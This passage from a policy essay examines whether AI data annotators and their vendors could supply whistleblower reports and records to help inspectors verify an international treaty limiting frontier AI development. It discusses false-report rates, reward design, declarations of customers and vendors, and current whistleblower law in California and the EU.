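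Arranging the interviews would be harder. Baker and colleagues recommend in-person meetings in a building that the inspectors secure, because an employer may be watching its staff or have tampered with their computers. Everyone would attend for the same length of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by a long visit. This would be easier to arrange for a laboratory with a few hundred employees in one city than for annotators working at home in a dozen countries. Video calls would be cheaper, but a vendor's monitoring software might record them.

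If an agreement banned training data on certain subjects, as Scher suggests it might, it could also require vendors to show a short list of those subjects to everyone they hire.

### Reasons to report

MIRI's draft treaty would protect contractors, suppliers and anyone else with relevant information, which covers annotators without naming them. It would prohibit retaliation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void confidentiality agreements that prevent protected reports.

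Retaliation against a freelancer is hard to prove, however. A vendor can stop offering her tasks without dismissing her, and annotation projects often end without warning. A treaty could require the vendor to show that it had another reason for stopping, or to pay her average earnings for some months after she makes a report.

Money might persuade more people to report. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A state's secret AI program wouldn't pay a fine, so an agreement's members would need a separate fund for rewards. An annotator who works five hours a week at $40 an hour earns about $10,000 a year, so a $1 million reward would equal about 100 years of her pay.

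The reward would also be worth a century of pay to someone who invents a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently. This removes most of the profit from lying, but an honest annotator would receive nothing for a correct report if the inspectors failed to find the evidence.

### From a report to an inspection

Under MIRI's draft, members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but an annotator who is right about a secret model may not be able to name a site. If her report gives the vendor, the project's code name and the dates, inspectors can ask the vendor which client paid for the work. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the vendor's records.

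The United States or China could also block an inspection of itself, because the draft requires consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. However, Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Why most reports would be wrong

Reports about lawful projects could easily outnumber reports about illegal ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 code-named annotation projects serves an illegal model, and that 20% of illegal projects and 0.5% of lawful ones draw a report. Among 10,000 projects, 2 of the 10 illegal ones and about 50 of the 9,990 lawful ones would draw a report. Only about 4% of the reports (2 of 52) would be right.

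MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If all 52 projects were in the same country and inspectors could trace each to a site, inspecting 20 of them at random would find fewer than one illegal project on average.

A second sign helps if it has a different source. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a project is illegal divided by the chance that it is lawful:

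Odds after a report = (1 / 999) × (0.20 / 0.005) ≈ 0.04

Suppose an inspector then finds that nobody can identify the customer's real owner. If this is true of 50% of illegal projects and 1% of lawful ones, the odds that the project is illegal rise by a factor of 50 to about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. This assumes that lawful projects with untraceable owners are no more likely to be reported than other lawful projects.

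A second annotator who repeats the same rumor adds much less. If a first report leads to a second in 60% of illegal cases and 50% of lawful ones, the second report raises the odds that a case is illegal by a factor of only 1.2.

| Evidence about a project | Chance that it is illegal |
|---|---|
| One annotator's report | 4% |
| A second report based on the same rumor | 5% |
| A report and an independent sign 10 times as common in illegal projects | 29% |
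| A report and an independent sign 50 times as common in illegal projects | 67% |

Requiring two signs also means that inspectors miss more violations. In the example with the untraceable owner, only one of the two reported illegal projects has the second sign. Inspectors would have one or two projects to visit instead of 52, but would miss nine of the ten illegal projects instead of eight.

Reports would be more reliable if an agreement greatly reduced lawful frontier development. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If the number of lawful annotation projects fell by 90% and the 10 illegal ones continued, inspectors would receive about 5 false reports and 2 true ones, so 29% of reports would be true.

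### Measures aimed at vendors

Vendors could supply the second sign. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms is designed for them, but several would transfer easily.

An agreement could require vendors to declare every customer that spends more than, say, $1 million a year, and who really owns each one. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would already make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are. A secret program might split a $10 million order among 11 front companies to stay below the threshold, but inspectors could add the orders together if the fronts shared an owner. A false declaration would itself be a violation, and inspectors could prove it without finding the model.

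Record keeping would burden vendors the least. Scher wants AI developers to keep records of important activities and hand over selected ones on request. He considers this easier to accept than permanent auditors but weaker as evidence. Vendors already keep invoices, payroll and task histories, so the agreement would mainly have to set how long they keep them and require a hash of each month's files.

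A reporting channel that overrides confidentiality agreements needs limits that both workers and customers understand. Baker and colleagues would let employees describe a suspected violation in general terms, but hand over models, data or code only through a system that keeps them confidential. An annotator could therefore name the project and describe its tasks, but couldn't email fifty of the model's answers to an inspector. Inspectors would have to run their classifier on a secured computer to compare the model's writing with that of known models.

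Interviewing managers would probably produce more information per hour than any other measure, since a few dozen people at a vendor may know who a large customer is. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Inspectors could question a vendor's salespeople, accountants and project managers separately about the same customer and compare their answers. But managers who know about a violation may have taken part in it, and they stand to lose a valuable contract if they reveal it.

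Verifiers can test the declarations by tracing payments. Suppose a developer reports buying $300 million of human data in a year, while vendors report receiving $340 million from it. At $1,000 per task, the $40 million difference would buy 40,000 tasks. Late invoices or different accounting years might explain the gap, so it would justify questioning the developer before an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that companies can forge financial documents, but forgery is harder when employees can report it.

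These measures would work only where a government enforced them. A state with a secret program could exempt its own vendors or warn them before an inspection. Informal middlemen like those in Kenya might never declare anything.

### Whom the law protects now

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, gives annotators little protection. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A freelancer who rates debt memos for a vendor is not the developer's employee and has no such responsibility. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees, so it would cover her only if a court considered her an employee.

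The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is much broader. It covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true, even if the report turns out to be wrong. A confidentiality agreement doesn't make her liable for a report that follows the directive's rules. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act.

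The directive covers breaches of EU law, however, so the EU would have to write an international agreement's limits into its own law before the directive protected people who reported breaches of them. Even then, it would do little to help a video labeler in Kenya whose middleman stopped sending her work.

### Costs to companies and workers

A register of customers and tasks would be an obvious target for hackers and spies because it would hold the plans of competing developers in one place. Mercor's customers were already nervous about their plans leaking after the breach of a single vendor.

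MIRI's draft would make this worse for companies, because its technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received. Each government could then learn which subjects the other country's models are weak in. Vendors could reduce the damage by declaring only the customer, the amount and a broad subject such as "finance", and by withholding the tasks until an inspector had a specific reason to ask for them.

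The danger to workers depends on where they live. An annotator who reports a secret state program may face espionage charges, and she would have little reason to trust a treaty that her government is already breaking. Asylum could help a few people with important evidence. A 1949 US law that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, but no country is likely to offer the same to thousands of annotators with vague suspicions.

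False reports would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If inspectors stopped work on a lawful project for four weeks, and its 500 annotators each normally worked five hours a week at $50 an hour, the annotators would lose $500,000. Fifty such stoppages would cost annotators $25 million. Inspectors should therefore let work continue while they check a report, unless they have other evidence.

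### Declared companies and hidden programs

Annotators would be most useful for checking a company that inspectors already know about. Such a company has declared its models and probably buys annotation from several vendors, so inspectors can compare its statements with the vendors' records and with what annotators remember.

Inspectors could also compare the tasks that vendors delivered with the training data the company showed them. If vendors delivered 50,000 tasks and the declared data contains only 30,000, the other 20,000 may have gone into a second, undeclared model, but developers also throw away many poor tasks and save others for testing. An inspector could pick 100 of the missing tasks and ask the company for the test results or the reason it rejected them. The company would find it difficult to invent convincing answers without knowing in advance which tasks the inspector would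 choose.

A declared company could still exceed a limit on computing power without its annotators noticing. It could train for twice as long on the same 30,000 tasks, and the vendors' records would match its declarations. Inspectors would need to monitor its chips to detect the extra training.

A program that is secret from the start has made no declarations that annotators could contradict. If it buys annotation from ordinary vendors through a front company, customer checks and random interviews give inspectors some chance of finding it, though a careful front company might pass both. Those measures would not expose a program that copies a lawful developer's data or relies on its own vetted experts.
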